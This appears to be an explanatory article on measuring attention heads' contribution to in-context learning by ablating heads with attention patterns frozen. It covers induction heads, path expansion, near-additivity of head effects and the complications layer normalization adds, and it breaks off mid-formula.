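# Measuring attention heads' contribution to in-context learning by removing them with attention patterns frozen

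## Attention heads, in-context learning and ablation

Pattern-preserving ablation measures how much one attention head, a small component of a transformer language model, contributes to the model's use of the text it has already read. A researcher runs the model once and records where every head attends, then runs it again with one head's output removed and all attention fixed to the recorded patterns, and compares the two runs' predictions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported more than 50,000 head ablations on small transformers at the AI company Anthropic. It built on the mathematical description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which much the same team had published a few months earlier.

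### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a training dataset of 16.2 billion words of web text, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A tokenizer may have a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front of it, but split the same name into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space.

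At every position in a text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the loss at that position is −ln *p*, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A loss of 3 nats means that the model gave the right token a probability of e⁻³, about 5%, and each one-nat decrease in loss multiplies that probability by about 2.7. Researchers usually average the loss over all positions in a text, but much of what follows depends on keeping the loss at an early position separate from the loss at a late one.

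Inside the model, each token first becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. A layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The stream at any depth is therefore just a sum: the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have written. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and a later layer can use an earlier layer's output only by reading it out of this sum. (Real models also rescale the stream before each reading, a step called layer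 normalization, which complicates the sums later on.)

Ordinary transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information from one position to another, and MLP layers, which process each position separately with nonlinear neurons and hold about two thirds of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers and trained models with at most two attention layers. They made this drastic simplification because attention was the part they could analyze.

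### Where a head attends and what it moves

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, twelve per layer in these small models. The layer is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own smaller matrix and adding up the outputs. Deleting a head therefore means leaving its output out of the sum.

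Each head performs two operations. It first works out how much to draw from each position. Every position yields a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of the current position's query with an earlier position's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The table of these weights, with a row for each position, is the attention pattern. The head then takes a value vector from every position, averages them according to the weights, and writes the result, after one more matrix multiplication, into the current position's residual stream. If *xⱼ* is the stream at position *j* and *Aᵢⱼ* is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, then

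output at position *i* = W_OV · Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼ xⱼ*,  with *A* = softmax(*x*ᵀ W_QK *x*).

The matrix W_QK combines the query and key weights and belongs to what Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV combines the value and output weights and belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves and writes. The circuits share no parameters, and one can hold the attention pattern fixed while changing everything else. The ablation method exploits this possibility.

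Because a head's QK and OV circuits are separate, a head that raises the probability of correct phrases can also raise the probability of incorrect ones. Elhage and colleagues examined a one-layer model in which one head raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The same head also had to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK circuit can match "in" and "at" with an earlier "keep", and its OV circuit can use "keep" to raise the probability of "mind" and "bay", but no part of the head handles all three words together. Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs and found them frequently.

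### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is when a model improves by using information in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers have measured it in two ways, and results from one may not hold for the other.

The broader measure is how far the loss falls at later token positions. Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against position in a context of 1,024 tokens and found that it fell as a power law, so predictions improved with more preceding text, but with diminishing returns. They also found that LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers on early tokens but did worse on later ones, so the transformers' advantage came from using longer contexts.

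The better-known measure is few-shot performance. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on prompts containing worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unfinished case. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model in this setting learns a new task or only recognizes one from its training.

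Olsson and colleagues built their ablation experiments around falling loss, which they summarized as the difference between the loss at the 500th token and the loss at the 50th. They chose this measure because it covers every use a model makes of its context and doesn't require anyone to pick tasks. They acknowledged that it isolates no particular behavior. A head that helps a model repeat a character's unusual surname could lower the loss late in a novel without helping the model do arithmetic from examples. Later researchers who remove heads have tended to report both the loss difference and few-shot accuracy. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses few-shot accuracy as its main measure and adds the loss difference for comparison with earlier work, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the two side by side.

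### Induction heads

Induction heads dominate this literature. In a text containing the sequence [A][B] … [A], where A and B stand for any two tokens, an induction head active at the second A attends to the B that followed the first one and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, so it does not depend on a stored table of which words go together. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, it helps a model complete "Durs" with "leys" once the name has appeared. It can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared snapshots of a model from before and after the short stretch of training in which induction heads form, and the later snapshot was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always preceded "Dursley".

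A single head cannot do this alone. Its score for an earlier position depends on what the residual stream holds at that position and at the current one. In the first layer, the stream at B holds only B, and nothing there indicates that an A came just before. Another head has to supply that information in an earlier layer. In the sequence "a b c a b", an example from *What Survives the Reset* (2026), the right continuation is "c", and the two heads work as follows:

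1. At every position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends one step back and adds the identity of the token there to the stream at its own position. The position of the first "c" now also carries the information "preceded by b".
2. In the later layer, the induction head reads this added information into its keys. At the final "b", its query matches the key at "c", so the head attends there.
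3. The induction head's OV circuit copies what it finds, and the logit for "c" goes up.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the first two steps K-composition, where a later head uses an earlier head's output to compute its keys. In the two-layer model they analyzed, this was the main way heads in different layers interacted. They later published a correction adding that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

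The evidence for the two-head circuit is good, at least in small models. Ordinary one-layer transformers never form induction heads and develop little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues modified the architecture so that each head could blend the key at every position with the key at the position before, which supplies the information a previous-token head would otherwise provide. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than usual. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the roles of the heads in a replication published with the paper. He replaced a previous-token head's attention pattern with an idealized one that attends only to the previous token, and this avoided 99% of the increase in loss caused by deleting the head. A simple idealized pattern for the induction head avoided about 65%, and allowing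 it to match on two preceding tokens added another 10%, so "find the last A" is only an approximation of what that head does. More recently, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that transformers trained on a stripped-down matching task formed the same circuit, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, and that single-layer models failed at the task.

Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 also builds induction heads another way, by copying position information and shifting it forward by one token. Because analyzing a head's weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers, they defined an induction head by its behavior, using tests of prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching means that, on a sequence of random tokens repeated several times, the head attends from each token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Copying means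 that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to words likely to come next in ordinary English. Both tests give scores on a continuous scale, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *What Survives the Reset*, which uses the same kind of random-token test, counts a head as an induction head when on average more than 0.3 of its attention goes to the correct token.

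Olsson and colleagues connect repeating random tokens to in-context learning in general by arguing that an induction head works like a nearest-neighbor search over the preceding text, which improves as the text gets longer and offers more cases to match. That would produce the falling loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The matching need not be literal. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a high prefix-matching score (0.85) and a modest copying score (0.20) that also helped with translation, attending to the foreign word whose translation was due next. This evidence makes it plausible that induction heads account for a good deal of in-context learning, but it does not show how much.

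### Ablation

To measure how much a head contributes, researchers remove, or ablate, it and see what changes. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a knockout experiment in genetics, in which biologists disable a gene and infer its function from what goes wrong. The simplest method replaces the head's output to the residual stream with zeros and leaves the weights of every other component unchanged. The resulting rise in loss is the head's marginal effect, the effect of removing it while all the other heads remain. Observing a model during training can show only that induction heads and in-context learning appear together, and some third development might cause both. Removing a head is an intervention, so it can test causation, and Olsson and colleagues considered their ablations by far their strongest evidence in the models where they ran them.

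The effect of removing particular heads needs to be compared with the effect of removing others. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from the openly available model Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy at continuing repeated synthetic sequences from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched set of random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also reduced it to 1.30%, so much of the drop was not specific to previous-token heads. Both models started with accuracy below 5%, which left little room for it to fall.

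The Pythia result raises a further difficulty with plain knockouts, which mix what a head's output adds to the prediction with how that output changes the attention of every later head. Previous-token heads do not themselves predict the repeated token. Removing them does harm largely because induction heads lose the keys they need and attend to the wrong places, but a plain knockout attributes all of this harm to the missing head. Olsson and colleagues wanted to isolate what a head's output adds to the prediction, so they held every head's attention pattern at its recorded values. Their method measures how much of the model's in-context learning passes through a given head under that condition.

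## How a head is removed while attention patterns stay frozen

The method began as a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, who wanted to know whether they could legitimately study where a head attends separately from what it moves. They imagined running a model twice on the same text, collecting every head's attention pattern in the first run and overriding the model's own attention with those patterns in the second. They named this the "freezing attention patterns trick". The output stays the same because the model would have computed the same patterns anyway. But the second run no longer needs the QK circuits, and in an attention-only model the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

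To measure anything by freezing patterns, a researcher must also change something in the second run. In the same paper, Elhage and colleagues changed the outputs of all heads at once. After saving the patterns, they ran the model while storing every head's output instead of adding it to the residual stream, so the model could predict only from the current token. In the next run they added the stored outputs back in, so predictions could also depend on routes through one head, but not through two heads in sequence. The drop in loss from each run to the next measured the contribution of routes through one more head. In their two-layer model, routes through two heads contributed little.

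That experiment ranks depths of processing rather than individual heads. Olsson and colleagues also froze the attention patterns, but removed only one head at a time.

### The two runs

```
for each batch of texts:

    run 1 (intact model):
        save the attention pattern of every head
        discard the logits

    for each head k:
        run 2 (head k removed):
            force every saved attention pattern
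            set the result vector of head k to zero
            save the loss at every token
```

A head's result vector is the weighted average of the value vectors, before the head's output matrix multiplies it. When this vector is zero, the head adds nothing to the residual stream. For each text, run 2 uses the attention patterns from run 1 on that same text, not an average or an idealized version. If run 2 deletes no heads, its losses must match the intact model's, which is a convenient way to test the code.

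Olsson and colleagues used the same 10,000 texts, each 512 tokens long, for every model. They compared the losses from run 2 with those of the unaltered model, which they had recorded separately. Because they kept the loss at every token, they could average it by position and see whether deleting a head did more harm late in a text than early. They also recorded the loss at one randomly chosen token from each text, which gave them a list of 10,000 numbers describing how the model's behavior changed.

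Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used the same procedure to find out which heads make a model better or worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word. They tested Pythia models and small GPT-2 models of their own, setting the chosen head's attention weights to zero and leaving all the other patterns alone. This removes the head in the same way, because its output is a weighted sum of vectors, which is zero when every weight is zero.

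### Full ablation and the three kinds of composition

Full ablation is the plain knockout, after which the model recomputes everything downstream, including attention. The two methods therefore differ in how they treat later heads that read the deleted head's output. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a later head can do this:

- **Q-composition:** the later head reads the earlier head's output into its queries, which changes what the current position matches against.
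- **K-composition:** the later head reads it into its keys, which changes which earlier positions match.
- **V-composition:** the later head reads it into its values, which changes what it moves but not where it attends.

The usual induction circuit depends on K-composition, and GPT-2's position-based alternative depends on Q-composition. An example of V-composition is a pair of previous-token heads in successive layers. The earlier head copies a token's identity one position forward and the later head copies it forward again, so the pair moves it two positions. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it behaves like one head with its own attention pattern.

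Two heads in different layers don't necessarily compose. In these small models, a head typically works with 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream, so a later head can easily read from directions the earlier one doesn't write to.

Q- and K-composition act through the attention pattern and V-composition does not, so freezing the patterns separates them:

| In later layers | Full ablation | Pattern-preserving ablation |
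|---|---|---|
| Queries | change | no effect on attention |
| Keys | change | no effect on attention |
| Attention patterns | change | stay as in the intact run |
| Values | change | change |
| MLP layers, if any | change | change |

The model may still compute queries and keys in run 2, and these may differ from the intact ones, but they have no effect because the saved pattern replaces the one they would have produced.

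Full ablation may do less damage than ablation with frozen patterns, even though it disturbs more of the model, because a later head that is free to change its attention may start attending to something useful that it had previously ignored. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and they altered what a chosen set of heads matched on, so that the model stopped completing the name. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They changed attention rather than deleting outputs, so the result bears only indirectly on ablation, but it is a reason not to treat the frozen-pattern effect as a lower bound on the full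 one. However, Aoyama and Wilcox report similar results from both methods in their reading-time experiments.

### One deleted head in a two-layer model

In the earlier example text, "a b c a b", the right continuation is "c". The model has a previous-token head in its first layer and an induction head in its second. Suppose a researcher deletes the previous-token head.

In the intact run, this head writes the identity of the preceding token at each position: "a" at position 2, "b" at position 3, "c" at position 4 and "a" at position 5. In run 2, all these vectors are missing. The consequences for the prediction at position 5 are as follows.

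At position 3, the first "c", the missing vector held the information "preceded by b". Without it, the induction head's key there would no longer match the query at position 5, but the forced pattern makes the head attend to position 3 exactly as before. In the intact run, the induction head also read this vector into its value at position 3 and carried "preceded by b" forward to position 5. That information is now lost, but the head still carries the identity of "c", which comes from the token's own vector and does not depend on the deleted head.

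At position 5, the final "b", the missing vector encoded that the previous token was "a". In the intact run, this vector contributed directly to the logits, where it could help predict what tends to follow "a b". Run 2 loses that contribution. Some induction heads also use such a vector in their queries, to match on two preceding tokens instead of one. Run 2 keeps any such effect on attention because the pattern is frozen.

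Vectors written at positions 2 and 4 can reach position 5 only through a second-layer head. Run 2 loses whatever such heads would have moved, in proportion to the attention weights they gave these positions in the intact run.

So the logit for "c" probably falls very little. The induction head still attends to the right place and copies the right token, even though the head it relied on to find that place has been removed. Under full ablation, however, the induction head finds no match. In that case, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing, so the boost to "c" disappears.

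Suppose the researcher deletes the induction head instead. This head normally writes a vector at position 5 that raises the logit for "c". No attention layer follows it, and heads in the same layer work in parallel, so deleting it changes no other head's attention pattern. Full and pattern-preserving ablation therefore give identical results.

In Olsson and colleagues' 2022 attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, so freezing attention patterns does not change the measured effect of deleting them. Freezing does affect the results for the earlier heads they depend on. In the models with MLP layers, induction heads form more in the second-to-last layer once there are five or six layers, so freezing can change their measured effect too.

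### Where to make the deletion

In ordinary transformer code, a head has to be removed before the layer multiplies its heads' concatenated outputs by the output matrix, because afterwards every number in the layer's output can contain contributions from every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that removed heads after this multiplication and showed that the resulting head effects were almost unrelated to the correct ones.

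Researchers disagree about whether a head's output is the vector before or after the output matrix. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that this makes no difference for deletion, because zeroing the vector before it is multiplied by the head's block of the matrix also zeroes the result.

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. Zeroing a shared value vector would delete several heads at once, so the researcher should instead zero the result vector, which is separate for each head. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes an ablation of this kind and applies it at every position in the text, not just the last. This matters because, in the two-layer example, deleting the previous-token head only at position 5 would have left its vector at position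 3 in the stream, and the induction head could have carried it forward.

### Whether to freeze normalization too

Removing a head affects layer normalization as well as attention patterns. Before each layer and before the logits, layer normalization subtracts the mean from the residual-stream vector, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned weights. Elhage and colleagues note that every step except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighboring weight matrices. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so removing one head changes it.

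Suppose the standard deviation at the last position is 10 in the intact run and 8 after the deletion. If the model then divides by 8, every remaining contribution to the logits grows by a quarter, including those from other heads. If the researcher holds the divisor at 10, the remaining contributions keep their size at this step, and the logits change only by what the deleted head supplied.

Olsson and colleagues most likely recomputed the normalization scales rather than freezing them. They say they force the attention patterns but do not mention forcing the scales. When they discuss the limits of their results, they also warn that the normalization before the logits "rescales things" and may mask the importance of individual heads. That warning makes sense only if the scale could change.

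Some later work freezes both the attention patterns and the normalization divisors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this to trace influences through a model on a single prompt, not to delete heads, and calls freezing attention patterns "a standard approach." *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) also treats the standard deviation as constant, so that contributions add up, and lists this among its limitations.

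Whether to freeze or recompute the scales depends on the question. Freezing them measures how much a head contributed to the logits that the intact model produced. Recomputing them measures how the model predicts without the head, given the old attention patterns, and so includes the effect of automatically rescaling everything else. Both measurements are reasonable, but their results are not interchangeable, so a comparison between two papers is unreliable unless both state which they used.

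### What a full sweep costs

The pass that records the attention patterns is the same whichever head is removed, so one recording per batch of texts is enough. A six-layer model with 12 heads per layer then needs 73 passes per batch, instead of the 144 it would need if the patterns were recorded again for each head. Each pattern for a 512-token text is a 512-by-512 table of weights, so storing the patterns of all 72 heads for 10,000 texts would mean storing almost 190 billion numbers. It is therefore more practical to finish every head on one batch before starting the next.

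Olsson and colleagues describe the ablations as by far their most computationally intensive measurement, partly because they repeated them throughout training. They saved 200 snapshots of each small model. For the six-layer model, that meant 14,400 ablations on about 5 million tokens each, or some 74 billion tokens in total, compared with about 10 billion in training. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token because it also needs a backward pass, but by this estimate the ablations still took more computation than training did. The work splits into many small jobs that each fit on a single GPU, so the team could often run them on spare capacity.

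Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute for a full sweep grows as *N*^1.33, where *N* is the number of parameters, because each ablation takes compute proportional to *N* and the number of heads grows as *N*^0.33. The cube root comes from how designers scale models up. In Olsson and colleagues' full-scale series, the width of the residual stream is always 128 times the number of layers. The parameters in one layer grow with the square of the width, so *N* grows as the cube of the number of layers, and the number of layers grows as the cube root of *N*.

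The number of heads follows the same rule only if every layer has the same number of them, and in this series the wider models mostly have more per layer. The 4-layer model, with 13 million parameters, has 8 heads per layer and 32 in total. The 24-layer model, with 2.7 billion, has 48 per layer and 1,152 in total. That is 36 times as many heads for about 208 times as many parameters, so the number of heads grows as roughly *N*^0.67 and the compute for a full sweep as about *N*^1.67. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one would multiply that compute by about 7,500, compared with about 1,200 under the published exponent. Growth in the number of heads slows at the top of the range because the 13-billion-parameter model has fewer but larger heads in each layer. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on any of these full-scale models.

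## Why the effects nearly add up in models without MLP layers

A sweep produces one number per head. These numbers can be treated as shares of what the model does only if they add up, meaning that the effect of deleting two heads together is about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. Effects in neural networks usually don't add up this way, but they nearly do in an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns. The way Elhage and colleagues write out a transformer shows both why this happens and how the sum can be wrong.

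### From layers to paths

With its attention pattern fixed, a head applies two matrices to the residual stream: the pattern *A* and W_OV, shortened to *W* from here on. Elhage and colleagues write the two together as a tensor product:

*h*(*x*) = (*A* ⊗ *W*) · *x*

The symbol ⊗ means that the matrix on its left acts across positions and the matrix on its right acts on the vector at each position. The two never interfere, so when head *b* reads what head *a* wrote, the parts multiply separately:

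(*Aᵇ* ⊗ *Wᵇ*) · (*Aᵃ* ⊗ *Wᵃ*) = (*AᵇAᵃ*) ⊗ (*WᵇWᵃ*)

An attention layer keeps the stream it receives and adds its heads' outputs. It therefore multiplies the stream by Id + Σ *Aʰ* ⊗ *Wʰ*, where Id is the identity, which changes nothing, and the sum runs over the heads in the layer. A two-layer model is then a product:

logits = W_U · (Id + Σ *Aᵇ* ⊗ *Wᵇ*) · (Id + Σ *Aᵃ* ⊗ *Wᵃ*) · W_E · *t*

Here *t* stands for the tokens of the text, W_E turns them into vectors, and W_U turns the final stream into logits. The index *a* runs over first-layer heads and *b* over second-layer heads. (The formula leaves out layer normalization, which comes back in further down, and biases, which in an attention-only model mostly amount to a constant added to the logits.)

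The brackets multiply out just as (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) becomes 1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because every term of the result belongs to one route from the input tokens to the logits:

- **The direct path**, Id ⊗ W_U W_E, runs through no head at all.
- **A single-head term**, *Aʰ* ⊗ W_U *Wʰ* W_E, runs through one head in either layer.
- **A virtual attention head**, *AᵇAᵃ* ⊗ W_U *WᵇWᵃ* W_E, runs through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head.

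With twelve heads per layer, a path can go through any one of the heads or skip the layer, which gives thirteen options at each layer. A two-layer model therefore has 169 path terms: one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual heads.

The direct path can only represent which tokens tend to follow the current one, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A single-head term is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, so although Elhage and colleagues could write down everything a one-layer model does, they could not keep it all in mind.

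The attention pattern of a virtual head is *AᵇAᵃ*, a product the model never computes explicitly. Suppose head *b*, at position 9, gives 0.8 of its attention to position 6, and head *a*, at position 6, gives 0.9 of its attention to position 2. This route carries information from position 2 to position 9 with weight 0.72. Adding up all such routes into position 9 gives a row of weights that sum to one, as in any attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues find virtual heads attractive in theory, partly because an ordinary head, with one pattern and 64 dimensions, is wasteful for a small job such as checking whether a text is in the past tense. Virtual heads are also plentiful, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. They could attend to the subject of the previous clause, for example, with one head finding the clause and another finding the subject.

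The expansion shows that freezing the patterns makes the logits linear in the tokens, because with every *A* constant, a single fixed matrix maps *t* to the logits. This matrix is specific to one text, since another text produces different patterns. Elhage and colleagues' models use position information only to compute queries and keys, so the frozen patterns include all of its effect. In a model such as GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream, the expansion has a second set of path terms that start from the position instead of the token.

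### What a deletion subtracts

Being linear in the tokens is not the same as being additive over heads. To see what happens to the sum when a head disappears, give each head *h* a gate *g_h*, a number that multiplies its output. The gate is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone:

logits = W_U · (Id + Σ *g_b* *Aᵇ* ⊗ *Wᵇ*) · (Id + Σ *g_a* *Aᵃ* ⊗ *Wᵃ*) · W_E · *t*

After expansion, each path term is multiplied only by the gates of the heads on its path. Setting one head's gate to zero therefore removes every term that contains that head and leaves the others unchanged. Olsson and colleagues note in a footnote that, in an attention-only model, pattern-preserving ablation is the same as subtracting from the logits all terms that contain the head.

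In the two-layer model, deleting any head removes 13 of the 169 terms, one for the head itself and one for each of the 12 virtual heads it belongs to. In the "a b c a b" example, the previous-token head's own term is the information at the final "b" that the token just before it was "a". The term for one of its virtual heads is the "preceded by b" information that the induction head carried forward from position 3.

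No route passes through the same head twice, so no gate is squared, and the logits are linear in each gate taken separately. Turning a head down to half strength therefore has exactly half the effect of deleting it, which a researcher can use to check an implementation. The slope of a logit with respect to a head's gate also equals the full effect of deleting the head, so a single backward pass with frozen patterns would give the effects of all heads on a chosen logit. This shortcut doesn't work for the loss, for reasons given at the end of this section.

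No route passes through two heads in the same layer, so gates multiply each other only across layers. The effects of heads within one layer therefore add up exactly, as do the effects of all heads in a one-layer model. In models with two or more layers, the effects of heads in different layers add up only approximately.

An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose the logit of the correct next token gets 1.0 from the direct path, 0.5 from a first-layer head *a* on its own, 2.0 from a second-layer head *b* on its own, and 0.1 from the route through both:

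logit = 1.0 + 0.5 *g_a* + 2.0 *g_b* + 0.1 *g_a g_b*

| Heads removed | Logit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| *a* | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| *b* | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Both | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The separate effects sum to 2.7, but removing both heads together has an effect of only 2.6, because each separate deletion also removes the shared 0.1. This double counting gets worse in deeper models, because summing the effects of deleting each head alone counts a route through five heads five times.

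The shared term can also be negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do a kind of memory management, freeing up room in the residual stream by reading what an earlier layer wrote and writing its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, a LessWrong post, followed up on this and identified heads and MLP layers that clear information that only early layers use. If head *b* erases most of what head *a* wrote, the shared term in the example might be −0.4 instead of 0.1. Deleting *a* then has an effect of 0.1, deleting *b* has an effect of 1.6, and deleting both has an effect of 2.1, which is more than the 1.7 we get by adding the separate effects.

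In such a case, pattern-preserving ablation still gives a sensible figure for *a*. Only 0.1 of the head's 0.5 reached the logits after the erasure, and the ablation measures that 0.1. Direct logit attribution, a popular shortcut, would give the whole 0.5, because it multiplies a head's output by W_U and ignores what later components do to that output. The post gives prompts on which the shortcut is misleading for this reason.

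### How much the shared paths matter

The algebra does not guarantee that the shared terms, which run through two or more heads, are small. A six-layer model with twelve heads per layer has 13⁶ path terms, about 4.8 million, and only 72 of them run through exactly one head. If the effects nearly add up in such a model, it is because the millions of shared terms happen to contribute little, which has to be checked by measurement.

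Elhage and colleagues first examined this through the weights of a single two-layer model. For each pair of heads, they divided the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the product *WᵇWᵃ* by the norms of *Wᵇ* and *Wᵃ*, then subtracted the ratio expected for random matrices. A ratio near the random level means that the later head's values don't draw on the earlier head's output more than chance would predict. They found no significant V-composition. However, they based this finding on a diagram they later corrected, and the corrected version showed somewhat more composition between heads.

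Their other test, which didn't depend on that diagram, measured all 144 virtual heads at once, because they might matter together even if each is negligible. Virtual heads are hard to delete because they exist only in the expanded equation, and the model never computes one that a researcher could set to zero. Running the expanded equation would be very slow, and exponentially slower with each extra layer. Instead, they stored and replayed head outputs, in the experiment that ranks depths of processing. The first run saves the attention patterns. The second leaves only the direct path, and the third adds the stored head outputs, which bring in the single-head terms. In that third run, the second-layer heads read a stream that contains first-layer outputs, so their new outputs include routes through two heads. A fourth run adds these new outputs, which brings in the virtual heads. In a two-layer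 model nothing is then left out, and the loss should match the intact model's.

In the invented example, the correct token's logit would rise from 1.0 to 3.5 and then to 3.6. A model with *L* layers needs *L* + 2 runs, even if it has millions of path terms.

Since the virtual heads contributed little, Elhage and colleagues split the single-head terms by layer. They concluded that anyone trying to understand this model should focus on the second-layer heads, which include the induction heads. They added that the result is only about V-composition and does not show that Q- or K-composition is unimportant.

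This is decent evidence for near-additivity in that model. If the 144 shared terms together hardly change the loss, deleting one head probably removes little beyond its own term. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the effects of helpful and harmful virtual heads could cancel in the total but still distort the figures for individual heads. The test also averages over all positions in a text, and virtual heads might matter more at late positions, where there is more earlier text to move information from.

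The bigger gap is in model depth. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in models of up to six layers, and Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models than in the one they tested. Repeating the test on the six-layer attention-only model would show how much the longer routes contribute, and it would take only eight runs per batch of texts, compared with 73 for a full sweep of the model's heads.

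### The argument that in-context learning must come from heads

In a footnote, Olsson and colleagues use the path expansion to justify their method. They argue that, apart from a rescaling by layer normalization, the logits of an attention-only model are a sum of terms from the heads and the direct path. The direct path depends only on the present token, so it can't contribute to in-context learning, which must all originate with the heads. Since the relationship between the heads' terms and the logits is almost linear, ablating heads with frozen patterns is "a principled way to measure their contribution".

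Even in deep models, the logits are exactly a sum of terms from the heads and the direct path, if each path's term is assigned to the last head it passes through. This is because the final residual stream is the token vector plus each head's output. In the invented example, *a* gets 0.5 and *b* gets 2.1, which together with the direct path add up to 3.6, with nothing counted twice. Ablation gives *a* 0.6 instead, because deleting *a* also removes the part of *b*'s output that came from *a*. The sum used in the footnote therefore differs from the sum that ablation measures, and the difference comes entirely from the virtual heads. If these are negligible, as they seem to be in the two-layer model, it makes no practical difference which sum is used.

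The most secure part of the footnote's argument is that in-context learning originates with the attention heads. This is also true in ordinary transformers with MLP layers, because only attention moves information from one position to another, so a model without heads could not use earlier tokens. Leaving out the MLP layers matters for the last step, where the heads' contributions are treated as a sum, because a nonlinear layer that combines the outputs of several heads prevents their contributions from separating that way.

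Any head that brings information forward from earlier tokens could be responsible for in-context learning, so the argument isn't specific to induction heads. In a one-layer model, which has no induction heads, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads largely copied tokens they attended to. They describe this as a very primitive form of in-context learning. The algebra gives a reason to trust the measurement, but the measurement is still needed to find out which heads matter.

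The word "contribution" is too broad here, because the near-linear relationship covers only what a head adds to the logits once every head's attention pattern is fixed. Working out where to attend is a large part of using context, and the second run skips it by reusing the patterns from the first. The relationship also applies to logits before layer normalization rescales them, whereas Olsson and colleagues report losses. Layer normalization and the loss calculation are both nonlinear.

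### What layer normalization leaves behind

Layer normalization takes a residual-stream vector *x* and computes

LN(*x*) = *γ* ⊙ (*x* − *μ*) / *σ* + *β*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, *γ* and *β* are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Everything except the division by *σ* folds into the neighboring weights, even the subtraction of the mean, which only removes the part of *x* that lies along one fixed direction.

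Since *σ* is a single number at each position, it can be factored out of the matrix products in a path term. Each term is then multiplied by 1/*σ* for every normalization it passes through. The direct path passes through only the normalization before the logits. A second-layer head's own term, which carries information from position *j* to position *i*, also passes through the one where the head reads position *j*. The normalization before the first layer can be handled by normalizing the embedding matrix once, because the stream there holds only the token vector. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a variable reweighting of the path terms, and say its main drawback is that terms passing through different normalizations are hard to compare.

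Freezing the scales along with the patterns makes these factors constant, so the gate argument still holds. If the model recomputes the scales, each *σ* depends on the gates and the logits are no longer linear in any gate, so even the one-layer model is no longer exactly additive.

The damage can be larger than it looks. Let *r* be the final residual stream after subtraction of the mean, and *c* the part of it that came from the deleted head. With a recomputed scale, the deletion lowers the logits by W_U times

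*c*/*σ*(*r*) + (*r* − *c*) · [1/*σ*(*r*) − 1/*σ*(*r* − *c*)]

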